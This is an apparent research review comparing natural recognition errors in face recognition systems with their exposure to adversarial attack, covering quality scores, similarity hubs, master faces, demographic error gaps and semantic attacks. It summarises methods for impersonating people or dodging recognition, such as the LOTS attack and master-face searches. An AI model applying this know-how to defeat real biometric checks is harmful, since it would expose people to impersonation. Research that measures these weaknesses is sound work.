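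Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*. They also found that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, with an accuracy of 34.2%, did worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A, and concluded that this kind of training can amplify natural weaknesses. Their fine-tuned models were made with the same two methods, TeCoA and FARE, so the result doesn't remove the doubt about the narrow training data. SigLIP2, a newer model without adversarial training, was the most reliable overall on their difficult pictures.

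### From fixed classes to unseen faces

Face recognition systems handle people who were not in their training data, and they apply a threshold to similarity scores instead of choosing among fixed classes, so difficult photographs can affect them differently. Poor lighting can make a classifier choose the wrong class, but in face recognition it may lower a photograph's similarity scores with all other photographs, including those of the same person. That would cause false non-matches and prevent some false matches. Findings about difficult ImageNet pictures are therefore a better guide to false non-matches than to false matches.

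The visible causes of ImageNet-A errors also apply only partly to face recognition. A classifier can learn to associate snow with shovels because its training pictures often show them together. A face recognition network hasn't been trained on pictures of a particular stranger, so it can't learn such an association for that person, but glasses or hairstyles that many people share could still cause errors.

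Error rates also differ greatly. The ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 24% of ImageNet pictures, so many of its errors are probably everyday near misses. A face recognition system with a false match rate of one in a million falsely matches only the most extreme non-mated pairs. Fragile patterns might account for a much larger or much smaller share of these false matches than of ImageNet errors.

The CLIP results probably apply best to face recognition, because CLIP also compares embeddings and can handle categories not listed during training. They suggest that a face recognition system could perform very well on difficult photographs and still be easy to attack. But CLIP picks the highest of several scores, so its accuracy doesn't show how often a wrong pair would pass a fixed threshold.

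## Image quality, recognition errors and ease of attack

Research on face image quality addresses the question more directly than ImageNet experiments do, because it compares the behaviour of face recognition networks with their recognition errors on ordinary photographs. In this field, quality means how useful an image is to a given recognition system, which can differ from how good the image looks. In *FaceQAN*, Babnik, Peer and Štruc (2022) proposed estimating quality with an adversarial attack. They assumed that an attack can hardly move the embedding of a good photograph but can easily move that of a poor one. They then tested whether the photographs with easily moved embeddings were also the ones that caused false non-matches.

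### How FaceQAN scores a photograph

FaceQAN uses a single photograph and a network whose gradient is available. There is no second photograph and no threshold, so the attack lowers the similarity between the photograph and its own altered copies:

1. The software makes 10 copies of the photograph and adds faint random noise to each. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the noise changes each value by at most $\epsilon=0.001$. Without this noise, the gradient would be zero.
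2. It attacks each copy with the basic iterative method, taking five steps of 0.0002.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between the original embedding and that of each attacked copy, then takes the mean $\mu_S$ and standard deviation $\sigma_S$ of the 10 results.
4. It mirrors the photograph left to right and computes the similarity $s_f$ between the original and the mirror image. A face that looks straight at the camera is nearly symmetrical, so a low value suggests a turned head.

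The quality score $Q$ combines these numbers:

$$q_{adv}=\frac{\mu_S+1}{2}\,(1-\sigma_S),\qquad Q=(q_{adv}\cdot s_f)^5$$

The fifth power spreads the scores between 0 and 1 without changing their order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sharp frontal photograph has a mean similarity of 0.98, a standard deviation of 0.005 and a mirror similarity of 0.95. It scores 0.72, while a blurred photograph with values of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.85 scores 0.20. Mirror similarity, the pose term, strongly affects the score because the formula halves any drop in mean similarity but applies a drop in mirror similarity in full.

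FaceQAN's attack is tiny, with an $\epsilon$ of about 0.13 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, though the starting noise can add as much again. Yang and colleagues' iterative attack needed a median change of 1.5 levels to dodge ArcFace, so FaceQAN will rarely reverse a decision. It measures the embedding's initial rate of change, which is closely related to the slope in the formula for adversarial distance. If an attacked copy has a similarity of $S$ to the original, its score with any other photograph can differ from the original's by at most $\sqrt{2-2S}$, which is 0.2 for $S=0.98$.

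Babnik and colleagues also noticed that the computed noise formed a pattern resembling a face on good photographs, but was closer to random speckle on poor ones.

### Do low scores predict false non-matches?

An error-versus-reject curve shows how well a quality score predicts errors. The researcher rejects the photographs with the lowest scores, a few per cent at a time, and recalculates the false non-match rate (FNMR) of the rest at the same false match rate. The curve falls quickly if the score predicts errors well, stays roughly flat if the score is unrelated to errors, and rises if photographs with higher scores produce more errors. A smaller area under the curve means a better score. Dividing the area by the share of photographs rejected gives the average FNMR over that range.

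Babnik and colleagues tested on four image collections at an FMR of 0.001. LFW contains everyday photographs from the web, CFP-FP compares frontal faces with profiles, and XQLFW pairs LFW pictures of very different quality. IJB-C, the largest, uses several images of a person in each comparison and includes many blurred or partly hidden faces. The table gives areas for ArcFace, multiplied by 1,000. SER-FIQ is an older score computed by disturbing the network at random instead of attacking the image.

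| Collection | FaceQAN, up to 20% rejected | SER-FIQ, up to 20% rejected | FaceQAN, up to 80% rejected | SER-FIQ, up to 80% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 0.66 | 0.77 | 1.84 | 2.49 |
| CFP-FP | 0.96 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 2.67 |
| XQLFW | 93.56 | 90.90 | 175.51 | 187.38 |
| IJB-C | 4.14 | 4.14 | 12.11 | 13.84 |

On IJB-C, the areas of 12.11 and 13.84 correspond to average FNMRs of about 1.5% and 1.7%. With FaceQAN, the rate averaged 2.4% over the first tenth of the rejections and 1.2% once more than 40% of the images were gone. Low FaceQAN scores therefore predict false non-matches. An unreliable quality score can instead make the error rate worse. With FaceQnet, a network trained to predict quality, the rate rose as the lowest-scoring images were removed, which gave an area of 42.12.

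The LFW result is much less reliable. LFW has only 3,000 mated pairs, so the areas up to 20% correspond to roughly 10 errors for FaceQAN and 12 for SER-FIQ. It also has only 3,000 non-mated pairs, and at an FMR of 0.001 the three highest-scoring ones set the threshold. XQLFW favours SER-FIQ because SER-FIQ scores were used to choose its pictures.

The FaceQAN scores in the table came from the CosFace network and the errors from the ArcFace network. Scores computed on ArcFace itself did slightly worse on IJB-C (12.21). The main exception was the CurricularFace network on profile photographs, where its own scores did better than CosFace's, with an area up to 80% of 2.17 compared with 5.99.

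Photographs that are easy to attack in one network tend to cause recognition errors in others. The photographs themselves may be the reason, since blur and pose affect every network. But these networks all have the same basic design and learned from closely related datasets, so they may also rely on the same fragile features.

### Random disturbances do almost as well

SER-FIQ, which Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *SER-FIQ*, introduced, relies on dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of a network's internal values. The software computes the embedding of one photograph 100 times with different values switched off, then measures the distances $d$ between the resulting embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_m$:

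$$q=2\,\text{sigmoid}\Big(-\frac{2}{m^2}\sum_{i<j}d(x_i,x_j)\Big),\qquad m=100$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps zero to one half. A photograph whose 100 embeddings are identical therefore has a quality of 1. When Terhörst and colleagues applied this method to the recognition network itself, they used dropout only between the last two layers, after the network had processed the picture. The method does not change any pixels, so the score cannot depend on finding a harmful pattern of image noise.

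If FaceQAN detected a weakness that only attacks expose, it should predict errors clearly better than SER-FIQ. On IJB-C, the two perform equally when up to 20% of images are rejected. Nearly all of FaceQAN's advantage at 80% rejection arises beyond 40%, and few operators could reject so many images.

Some of the advantage also comes from the mirror image, which involves no attack. Babnik and colleagues removed the pose term, which uses the mirror image, and tested the attack alone on LFW and CFP-FP with three networks. For ArcFace on LFW, the area up to 20% (lower is better) rose from 0.66 to 0.99, worse than SER-FIQ's 0.77. For ArcFace on CFP-FP, it rose from 0.98 to 1.25, only slightly better than SER-FIQ's 1.30. The attack alone still did better than SER-FIQ on this measure in five of the six combinations of dataset and network, so it may add something. Babnik and colleagues did not test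 the mirror image alone, which would have shown how much the attack contributes.

Later comparisons narrowed the gap. In *DifFIQA* (2023), a study by the same three researchers, FaceQAN had an average relative area of 0.758 with the AdaFace network, against 0.812 for SER-FIQ. A value of 1 here means that rejecting photographs does nothing for the error rate. But SER-FIQ had no result for XQLFW, and about four fifths of the gap on the other six collections came from LFW, with its handful of errors. Babnik, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FROQ*, repeated the comparison on eight collections with four networks. Averaged over everything, FaceQAN scored 0.800 and SER-FIQ 0.806. These are some of the averages for ArcFace, with up to 20% of images rejected:

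| Score | What it uses | Relative area |
|---|---|---|
| GraFIQs | Size of the network's gradients | 0.817 |
| SER-FIQ | Movement under random dropout | 0.805 |
| FaceQAN | Movement under attack, and the mirror image | 0.792 |
| FROQ | Strength of signals inside the network | 0.783 |
| CR-FIQA | Training to predict how clearly a face belongs to its own identity | 0.759 |

FROQ scores a photograph by measuring how strongly four or five of the network's layers respond to it, without altering the photograph. The researchers chose those layers using 500 calibration photographs and a reference score based on mirror images, faint random noise and small black squares, again with no attack. FROQ predicted errors slightly less well when they replaced this reference with any of three leading trained methods.

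The result for FROQ suggests a reason why random and computed disturbances agree. A raw embedding has a length as well as a direction, and the cosine depends only on the direction. If a blurred face activates the network weakly, its raw embedding may be short, and the same disturbance will turn it further. For example, a disturbance of length 2 at right angles to the embedding reduces the cosine with the original direction to 0.995 if the embedding has length 20, but to 0.93 if it has length 5. Ordinary differences in light or expression would also turn the short embedding further. The photograph would then be prone to false non-matches and easy to attack for the same reason, even without a special pattern that only an attacker can exploit.

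Other methods also find instability without an attack. *PreFIQs* (2026) measures how much an embedding changes after pruning, which deletes some of the network's parameters. It matched or beat leading methods on eight collections without any training of its own. *ViTNT-FIQA* (2026) measures how steadily a vision transformer refines its representation of the face from one layer to the next, without altering the image or the network.

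But some forms of sensitivity are more informative than others. In *ViT-FIQA*, Atzori, Boutros and Damer (2025) compared methods over longer rejection ranges. With ArcFace, the smaller version of GraFIQs had an average area of 0.048, about twice SER-FIQ's 0.024. BRISQUE, which rates how natural any picture looks, did worse still at 0.064. Terhörst and colleagues had likewise found that rejecting the pictures with the worst visual quality often raised the error rate. A face in sharp focus can still be turned away or partly covered, and FaceQAN sometimes rated blurred frontal photographs above sharp ones with a turned head.

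Some natural errors are barely detectable with any of these scores. *FROQ* reports a relative area of 0.962 for FaceQAN with ArcFace on CALFW, a collection that pairs photographs of the same person at different ages. That is barely better than rejecting photographs at random. On CFP-FP, the figure was 0.457. Both photographs in a CALFW pair may be excellent and hard to disturb, but the system can still miss the match because the face has changed with age. A score computed from one photograph cannot detect the age gap between two.

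FaceQAN is the most direct evidence so far that photographs prone to natural recognition errors are also easier to disturb with computed noise. Babnik and colleagues did not compare photographs with equal score margins, or check whether movement under attack predicts errors among photographs that SER-FIQ rates equally. Without those comparisons, the result supports a link across images but doesn't identify the learned features responsible.

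### False matches and faceless records

The tests of FaceQAN and SER-FIQ count false non-matches, but poor quality affects false matches differently. In *Probabilistic Face Embeddings*, Shi and Jain (2019) gradually degraded good photographs and tracked the similarity scores. The system tended to miss the match when only one photograph of a mated pair was poor. When both photographs of a non-mated pair were poor, the score tended to rise until the system accepted two strangers as the same person.

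Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, found a likely explanation. They degraded 10% of 10,000 face photographs with blur, low resolution, rotation or objects covering the face, then used software to group similar embeddings. The degraded faces of many different people formed one large group, far from the recognisable photographs of those people. Naturally unrecognisable faces from ordinary pictures formed a similar group. This second group contained a mix of dark, blurred and covered faces, so visual similarity alone does not explain it. Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, also found such a group, and hard but still recognisable faces were close to it.

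Deng and colleagues then treated every pair with a photograph too close to this group as a non-match. On a test of single images from IJB-C, this reduced the error rate by 58% at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. Rejecting these pairs probably removed some of the highest scores between photographs of different people, which would allow a lower threshold and so fewer missed matches.

*Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, November 2026) found similar behaviour at a much larger scale, although its aim was to count the people in IJB-C who also appear in WebFace42M, a training collection of about two million identities. For each of 3,567 IJB-C subjects, the study compared up to eight images with one record per training identity and kept the highest cosine. It flagged the subject if that cosine exceeded 0.5208, a level that only 0.1% of comparable searches reach when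 the person's own record is left out. Over two million comparisons, that corresponds to an FMR of about one in two billion.

The audit flagged 510 subjects. For 34.5% of them, compared with a base rate of 3.3%, the best match was a training record with no discernible face, such as a blank crop, a uniform colour or a severe blur. Thirty records accounted for 184 of the flags. Dai and colleagues call such records similarity hubs because they score highly with many people.

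Each of these flags is the best match among millions of comparisons in a search for duplicated people, not a false match from a recognition test, and many are correct. When a reviewer inspected 100 of them, 42 could not be judged because the training record showed no usable face, but 40 of the other 58 showed the same person on both sides. The 34.5% therefore does not measure how often a deployed system confuses two travellers. The flags do show that a network can give extremely high scores to pairs in which one picture contains no visible face, so facial resemblance cannot explain those scores.

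The hubs seem to attract mainly poor images. Dai and colleagues ran the same audit on three collections of photographs that other researchers had taken under controlled conditions, and flagged only three of the 1,522 people. If faceless records had attracted those faces as often as they attracted IJB-C subjects, they alone would have produced about 75 flags. The difference fits the finding by Deng and colleagues that unrecognisable pictures group together, and it favours missing information over hidden patterns as the cause. But Dai and colleagues did not report the quality of the IJB-C images behind the flags, so the link to poor images is an inference.

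The audit also doesn't show whether such images are easy to attack. FaceQAN's results suggest that a poor photograph's embedding is easy to shift, which should help an impersonator. But that embedding also starts far from the embedding of the victim's clear reference picture, so the impersonator has to shift it farther. Which effect is larger could vary between pairs of images, and could reverse if the reference picture is also poor.

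A newer quality measure could help to separate them. *TransFIRA+* (Tu, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) averages the embeddings of each person's photographs to find that person's centre. It then takes an image's similarity to its own person's centre and subtracts its similarity to the nearest other person's centre to get the image's separation. An image with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 has the same separation, 0.1, as one with 0.3 and 0.2. A negative separation means that the image is closer to another person's centre than to its own. *TransFIRA+* also trains a network to predict both the separation and the similarity to the person's own centre from the image alone.

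In a test on long-range surveillance footage, they used the predictions to discard bad frames and give more weight to good ones. This raised the share of mated comparisons that ArcFace accepted at an FMR of one in a million from 8.5% to 59.8%. The separation works much like a score margin for a single image and is measured without perturbing the image. Researchers could therefore run FaceQAN's attack on images with equal separation and test whether those the attack moves most easily cause more false matches or false non-matches on other photographs of the same people.

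## People and groups with more errors and their exposure to attack

A blurred photograph can make anyone hard to recognise, but some people may cause errors in one photograph after another. In 1998, Doddington and colleagues gave animal names to the users of speaker recognition systems, which identify people by voice. Researchers now use the same names for faces, and Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, define them as follows:

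- Sheep match themselves well and others poorly.
- Goats are hard to match, even to themselves.
- Lambs are easy to impersonate.
- Wolves are good at impersonating lambs.

Goats therefore cause many of the false non-matches, and wolves and lambs cause many of the false matches. If people with more natural errors are also more vulnerable to adversarial attack, goats should need only small changes to dodge recognition, wolves should need only small changes to impersonate others, and lambs should be easy to impersonate.

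### Do the labels describe people or systems?

Popescu-Bodorin, Balas and Motoc (2012), in *The Biometric Menagerie*, object that the labels depend on the system's settings as well as on the person. They ran 12 tests on one collection of iris photographs, using two ways of encoding the iris, three code sizes and two security settings, and identified the most extreme wolf and goat in each test. Seven images were the wolf in at least one test, and none was the wolf in more than four. The goat changed less often, with one image being the goat in eight of the 12 tests. One eye supplied the wolf in one test and the goat in another.

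These tests followed only the most extreme image, which could change even if the rest of the ranking stayed much the same. Iris codes also differ from face embeddings. A stronger test would rank everyone by their number of errors and compare the whole ranking across face recognition systems.

Popescu-Bodorin and colleagues also point out that similarity is symmetric. If one person falsely matches another, the second also falsely matches the first, so it is arbitrary to call one a wolf and the other a lamb. The cosine similarity of face embeddings is symmetric too. The distinction between wolf and lamb does make sense in an attack, because the attacker alters only one of the two pictures.

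Another objection is that chance alone will give some people more false matches than others. A large test can address this. Comparing 14,000 people with one another at a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million should produce about 98 false matches. If these were spread randomly, one or two people would probably have two each, but the chance that anybody had three or more would be below 1%. A person with five would almost certainly be a wolf, at least for that system and that photograph.

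### Twelve faces and 2,622 targets

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, used Doddington's names to explain the results of an attack. For each of the 2,622 people in the VGG Face network's training data, they made a template by averaging the network's embeddings of up to 50 photographs. They chose 12 source faces by hand, six from the training data and six from outside it, and tried to make one photograph of each match everyone else's template.

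Their attack, layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS), changes a photograph $x$ until its embedding $f(x)$ is close enough to a target embedding $t$. It repeatedly computes the gradient of the squared distance between the two and moves the pixels in the opposite direction:

$$\eta=\nabla_x\,\tfrac{1}{2}\|t-f(x)\|^2$$

The researchers scaled each step so that no pixel value changed by more than one level, and gave up after 500 steps. They attacked three systems based on the same network. One was the complete network, which assigns each image one of the 2,622 names. The other two compared embeddings with the templates, one by Euclidean distance and the other by cosine distance, with thresholds that accepted one stranger in 1,000.

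On both embedding systems, the source faces could reach all their targets. On the classifier, each source face failed to reach between 41 and 45 targets, and these were largely the same people for all 12 sources. This overlap can't be a coincidence, because two source faces that each failed on 44 random targets would have shared fewer than one on average.

Rozsa and colleagues conjecture that the unreachable people are goats, meaning people the network has difficulty recognising. They did not report whether the network made more errors on ordinary photographs of these people. If it did, people prone to false non-matches would be harder to impersonate, which would not show a shared weakness. The relevant attack for goats is dodging, which the experiment didn't include. The effect also disappeared on the embedding systems, so it may have come from the classifier's final layer, which face recognition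 systems don't use for people who weren't in the training data.

The link to wolves is also a conjecture. The researchers measured how visible each change was using the similarity score from their attribute experiments, where 1 means no visible difference. When they attacked the classifier through its embeddings, the average score was 0.994 for the actor Ewan McGregor and 0.970 for Hugh Laurie. They suggest that a face close to the average is naturally closer to other faces, while a distinctive face like Laurie's needs a stronger change. They liken McGregor and Halle Berry to wolves.

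But they did not measure how close any of the 12 faces was to the average, or count how many strangers each unaltered photograph matched. The study used one photograph of each person, so the differences could also come from the photographs. For example, noise tends to lower this kind of similarity score more on smooth areas than on detailed ones. If average faces do start closer to everyone else, their smaller score margins could explain both the accidental matches and the easier attacks.

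The evidence from comparing systems is stronger. The cosine system made fewer natural errors than the Euclidean one but was slightly easier to attack. For Pierce Brosnan, the average similarity between the original and altered photographs was 0.991 on the cosine system and 0.988 on the Euclidean one. The difference is small, but the researchers found it statistically significant across more than 2,600 targets.

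### Master faces

Other researchers have tried to build an artificial wolf. A master face is a generated image that matches as many people as possible. For a collection of photographs $v_1,\dots,v_n$, one of each person, it is the image

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[s(x,v_i)\ge\tau\big]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A master face contains no hidden noise and need not resemble any particular victim.

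In *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020), Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues searched for such images with StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic face. Their program generated 22 faces at a time, scored each by its average similarity to everyone in a collection, and used the scores to choose the next 22. After 1,000 rounds, the best faces succeeded as attacks in only four of 16 combinations of master face, recognition system and test collection. In those four, they matched between 6% and 35% of people. The thresholds were loose, with FMRs of about 1% to 3% on ordinary photographs. The attack failed in every test on the two systems trained on MS-Celeb, a much larger set of photographs than the one used to train the network in the search.

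*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) reported that a single generated face could match more than 20% of the people in the LFW collection at a false match rate (FMR) of about 0.001. Nine such faces together matched 40% to 60%. At that FMR, nine ordinary photographs would be expected to match less than 1%.

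Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* that master faces lie in crowded regions of the embedding space. Six of the eight they generated in their main experiment looked like boys or older men, while most of the photographs used to train the recognition systems showed people aged 21 to 40. A network trained on few children's faces may place different children too close together. This crowding could cause natural errors as well as help attackers, because strangers in a crowded region should match one another more often, and an attacker's image that falls there should match many of them.

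The two effects need not be equally large. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and a master face scores 0.30 with each of two people whose embeddings otherwise have nothing in common. The two people's similarity to each other is only $0.30\times0.30=0.09$. This is higher than the near-zero score typical of strangers in many modern networks, but far below the threshold. A master face can therefore match many people who would rarely be mistaken for one another.

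Terhörst and colleagues tested the published master faces from Shmelkin and colleagues and the 2020 study on six newer recognition models. At an FMR of 0.001, the images matched an average of 0.01% to 0.31% of people, where an ordinary photograph of a stranger would match about 0.1%. Shmelkin and colleagues had reported 17% to 22% for people not used in their search. Match rates on the newer models were low even on LFW, which both groups had used to create the images. The original success therefore depended mostly on the particular networks rather than on some people being easy to match on every model.

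Master faces can still work on new people. In one experiment in *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023), ten generated faces matched 60% to 66% of the 2,500 people used to create them and 57% to 58% of 2,500 others. A crowded region can evidently contain people whose faces were not used to find it.

*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) showed that modern systems also have such regions. Its master faces, tuned to the target system, matched up to 9.5 times as many people as the same number of ordinary photographs. The absolute rates were low. With five attempts at an FMR of one in 10,000, the tuned faces matched 0.14% of LFW photographs on Amazon's Rekognition service, compared with 0.05% for ordinary photographs. The 9.5-fold increase, on an open-source model, was from 0.008% to 0.076%, which is only a handful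 of faces.

Paik and colleagues also tested Rekognition with master faces created for another network. These matched more people than ordinary photographs did in 14 of 18 comparisons, but usually less than twice as many. Different networks may therefore place some of the same people close together, though much less than the results from 2021 suggested. The master faces tuned to Rekognition looked like white men but also matched women and people of other races, so the matches did not depend on an obvious resemblance.

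This is the best evidence so far that uneven embeddings help impersonators succeed more often than the average false match rate (FMR) would suggest. Connecting the attack to natural errors would still require checking whether the people a master face matches also have more false matches with ordinary strangers.

### Measuring robustness by group

Comparing groups requires less data about each person, and it can show whether the groups with more natural errors are also more vulnerable to attack. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) compared groups by how far their photographs were from a classifier's decision boundary. Its face experiments used networks that predicted age group or similar attributes, not identity.

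They estimated the distances in three ways. Two attacks, DeepFool and one by Carlini and Wagner, each give an upper limit. The third method, randomised smoothing, averages the network's answers over many noisy copies of a photograph and calculates a radius within which the averaged answer will very probably stay the same. This radius is a lower limit for the smoothed classifier, not the original one.

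For each group $P$, the researchers then drew a curve showing the share of photographs that the network classified correctly and that were farther than $t$ from the boundary:

$$I_P(t)=\frac{\#\{x\in P:\ x\text{ is classified correctly and }d(x)>t\}}{\#P}$$

They summarised the bias as the relative difference between the area under this curve for one group and the area for everyone else. A negative value means the group is less robust.

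The area equals the group's accuracy multiplied by the average distance of its correctly classified photographs, so natural errors lower it. Suppose the network classifies 80% of one group and 60% of another correctly, and the correctly classified photographs in both groups are on average 0.10 from the boundary. The areas are then 0.08 and 0.06, so the second group looks 25% less robust even though its correct answers are just as hard to change. To test for a link with natural errors, a researcher would have to compare distances among correctly classified photographs only and report accuracy separately.

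In UTKFace, a collection of photographs labelled by age, gender and race, those labelled "Black" were less robust and those labelled "Asian" more robust in every fully trained network. Photographs of people under 15 were also more robust, and photographs of people aged 40 to 60 were less robust. The published comparison treats age and race separately, so age differences between the racial groups could explain some of the racial difference in robustness.

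Other group differences varied between networks. Across all the study's image collections, over 80% of the biases already had their final direction after one pass through the training data. Most of the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, and the researchers conclude that this pretraining introduced biases. Group differences in robustness can therefore have causes other than the number of face photographs from each group.

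### Commercial services and damaged photographs

In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021) audited commercial services from Amazon, Face++ and Microsoft. They tested predictions of gender, age and smiling, but not face matching. They altered images with filters in a free image editor, which added random colour noise, scattered nearby pixels or imitated newspaper print. They call the study an adversarial audit, but they did not compute changes to fool a particular network.

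The table shows the percentage-point gap in gender classification accuracy between the best and worst groups. CelebSet contains 1,600 celebrity photographs, FairFace has varied photographs from the web, and the Chicago Face Database has studio portraits.

| Photographs | Amazon | Face++ | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebSet, original | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| CelebSet, scattered pixels | 5.5 | 17.5 | 6.5 |
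| CelebSet, colour noise | 1.8 | 22.8 | 36.3 |
| FairFace, original | 10.0 | 15.8 | 20.2 |
| FairFace, colour noise | 73.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Chicago, original | 7.7 | 21.3 | 1.0 |
| Chicago, newspaper print | 71.8 | 93.3 | 11.5 |

The gaps between groups on the original photographs were small only for CelebSet. Damaging the photographs usually widened the gaps, but part of the change came from face detection. With colour noise on CelebSet, Amazon's service failed on almost everyone, finding a face in only 20 of the 1,600 photographs, so its gender gap stayed below 2 points.

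A growing gap in error rates doesn't prove that damage affects one group more than another. Suppose two groups' classification scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1 and average 3.0 and 2.5 above the decision boundary. Their error rates are 0.1% and 0.6%, a gap of half a percentage point. If noise lowers every score by 2, the error rates become 16% and 31%, and the gap grows to 15 points. The noise lowers both groups' scores equally, but the group with the lower average has more people close enough to the boundary to be pushed across it.

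With colour noise on the first two collections and newspaper print on the third, the group with the lowest accuracy also changed in five of the nine combinations of service and collection. In three of those five, it changed from Black women to Black men. Black people often had the lowest accuracy both before and after the images were damaged, but not always. On FairFace, Amazon's accuracy with colour noise was lowest for East Asian men.

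### Do the group rankings agree?

Errors in face matching follow a different pattern from these attribute errors. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*, a 2019 NIST study of 189 algorithms, found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. On good-quality photographs from immigration applications, the rates were highest for people from West and East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, though several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asians. Women had more false matches than men, and children and older people had more than other adults.

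False non-match rates varied much less between groups, usually by a factor below three, and the groups ranked differently. On American police photographs, these rates were higher for Asian people and American Indians than for Black and white people. On lower-quality border photographs, they tended to be higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. These figures describe algorithms from 2019, and newer algorithms may have smaller or different gaps.

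The groups' rankings by error rate and by robustness agree only in part. Black people had elevated false match rates in NIST's tests and less robust age predictions in the study by Nanda and colleagues. East Asians also had high false match rates with most algorithms, yet age predictions were more robust for photographs labelled "Asian". On police photographs, false non-match rates were lower for Black people and higher for East Asians, the reverse of what the age experiment would suggest. But the studies used different tasks, networks and photographs, so comparing them provides little evidence for or against a common cause in face matching.

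Many master faces looked like children or older people, two groups with more false matches in NIST's tests. But all eight in the main experiment by Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues were male, while NIST found more false matches among women. This is at least partly because the photographs used in the search showed mostly men, since a search restricted to women produced female master faces.

In a VGG-Face experiment by Li, Khalil and colleagues, pale-skinned men could most easily impersonate other pale-skinned men. This is the closest test of attacks on recognition itself, but it compared targets for only one group of attackers, so it didn't establish which group is most exposed overall.

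Two groups could differ greatly in natural errors but only modestly in how easy they are to attack. Suppose that strangers' scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.11, as Parlayıcı and colleagues measured, and that a threshold of 0.41 gives one group an FMR of one in 10,000. Another group would have 100 times as many false matches if its scores were on average 0.15 higher. Its average margin would be 0.26 instead of 0.41, so with equal slopes an impersonator would need about 37% less change. If the scores of mated pairs were also higher in that group, its members would have fewer false non-matches and would find dodging harder. A larger difference in adversarial distance than expected from the margins would suggest a further weakness, but none of these group studies measured adversarial distance for face matching.

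## Searching pose, lighting and expression for failures

Researchers can also look for recognition failures by changing things that people notice, such as the angle of the head, the light or a smile. A program searches for a combination of these changes that makes the network fail, much as an attacker searches for harmful noise. But the result looks like another photograph of the person, one that a camera could in principle take. This tests whether the failures an attacker can find also occur within the range of ordinary photographs.

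### Moving a face inside a generator

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, searched StyleGAN, the face generator also used to make master faces:

1. They generated a face from a latent code, StyleGAN's list of 512 numbers.
2. They took five directions that other researchers had found in the space of latent codes. Moving the code along one of them mainly changes the face's pose, apparent age, gender, smile or eyeglasses.
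3. They inspected many generated faces and judged by eye how far a face could move in each direction and still show the same person. These limits, $\epsilon_i$, were 0.5 for pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.8 for smile and 0.2 for gender.
4. They used projected gradient descent to search for movements $\delta_i$ that made the network prefer a different person.

The movements also had to satisfy a joint limit:

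$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(\frac{\delta_i}{\epsilon_i}\right)^2\le 1$$

For example, moving the pose by 0.3 uses 36% of this budget, so the smile can then move by at most 0.64.

The networks had to find each altered face in a gallery containing one picture each of 100,000 generated people, with no threshold for a match. An unaltered picture would match itself perfectly, so every failure came from the changes. The table shows the percentage of 5,000 faces for which the search succeeded, first with one attribute at a time and then with all five. The two FaceNet models were trained on different photographs.

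| What the search could change | ArcFace | FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | FaceNet (VGGFace2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Age | 1.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Gender | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Smile | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Eyeglasses | 4.4 | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| All five | 15.1 | 23.1 | 29.0 |

The single-attribute figures for ArcFace add up to only 6.2%, so most of its failures seem to require changing several attributes at once. Accuracy under attack also fell as the gallery grew, from roughly 85% with 5,000 people to 70% with a million.

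Pérez and colleagues ranked the attributes by how much of each successful change went into each one, relative to its limit. Eyeglasses came first for all three networks, while smile and gender took the last two places. Gender had the tightest limit, so its low rank partly reflects the researchers' choice of limit.

They then used a different attack, with no size limit, to look for the smallest change that would fool each network. It succeeded on all 5,000 faces, but only 3 of the changes for ArcFace, and 10 and 13 for the FaceNet models, were within the joint limit. The first search had found 753 such changes for ArcFace, so the second clearly missed many smaller ones. It also relied more on gender, which ranked first for two of the networks. Some of these large changes probably turned the face into somebody else's, so the network was right to reject it.

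### Searching a face simulator

In *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) used a three-dimensional head model instead of StyleGAN. Its shape settings come from 3,800 scans of real heads, and other settings control skin texture, expression, pose and light. For each test, the simulator drew the same head from the front and from the side, and a network classified the two pictures as showing the same person or different people.

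The search program draws settings from a normal distribution, tests the resulting pictures and shifts the distribution towards settings that lower the similarity score. It needs only the score, not the network's gradient. In the first experiment it varied 30 settings for shape and texture. An ArcFace network that was 99.1% accurate on real photographs from LFW recognised 99 of 100 randomly generated people. When the program searched for failures, the network recognised the person in only 36 of 100 runs.

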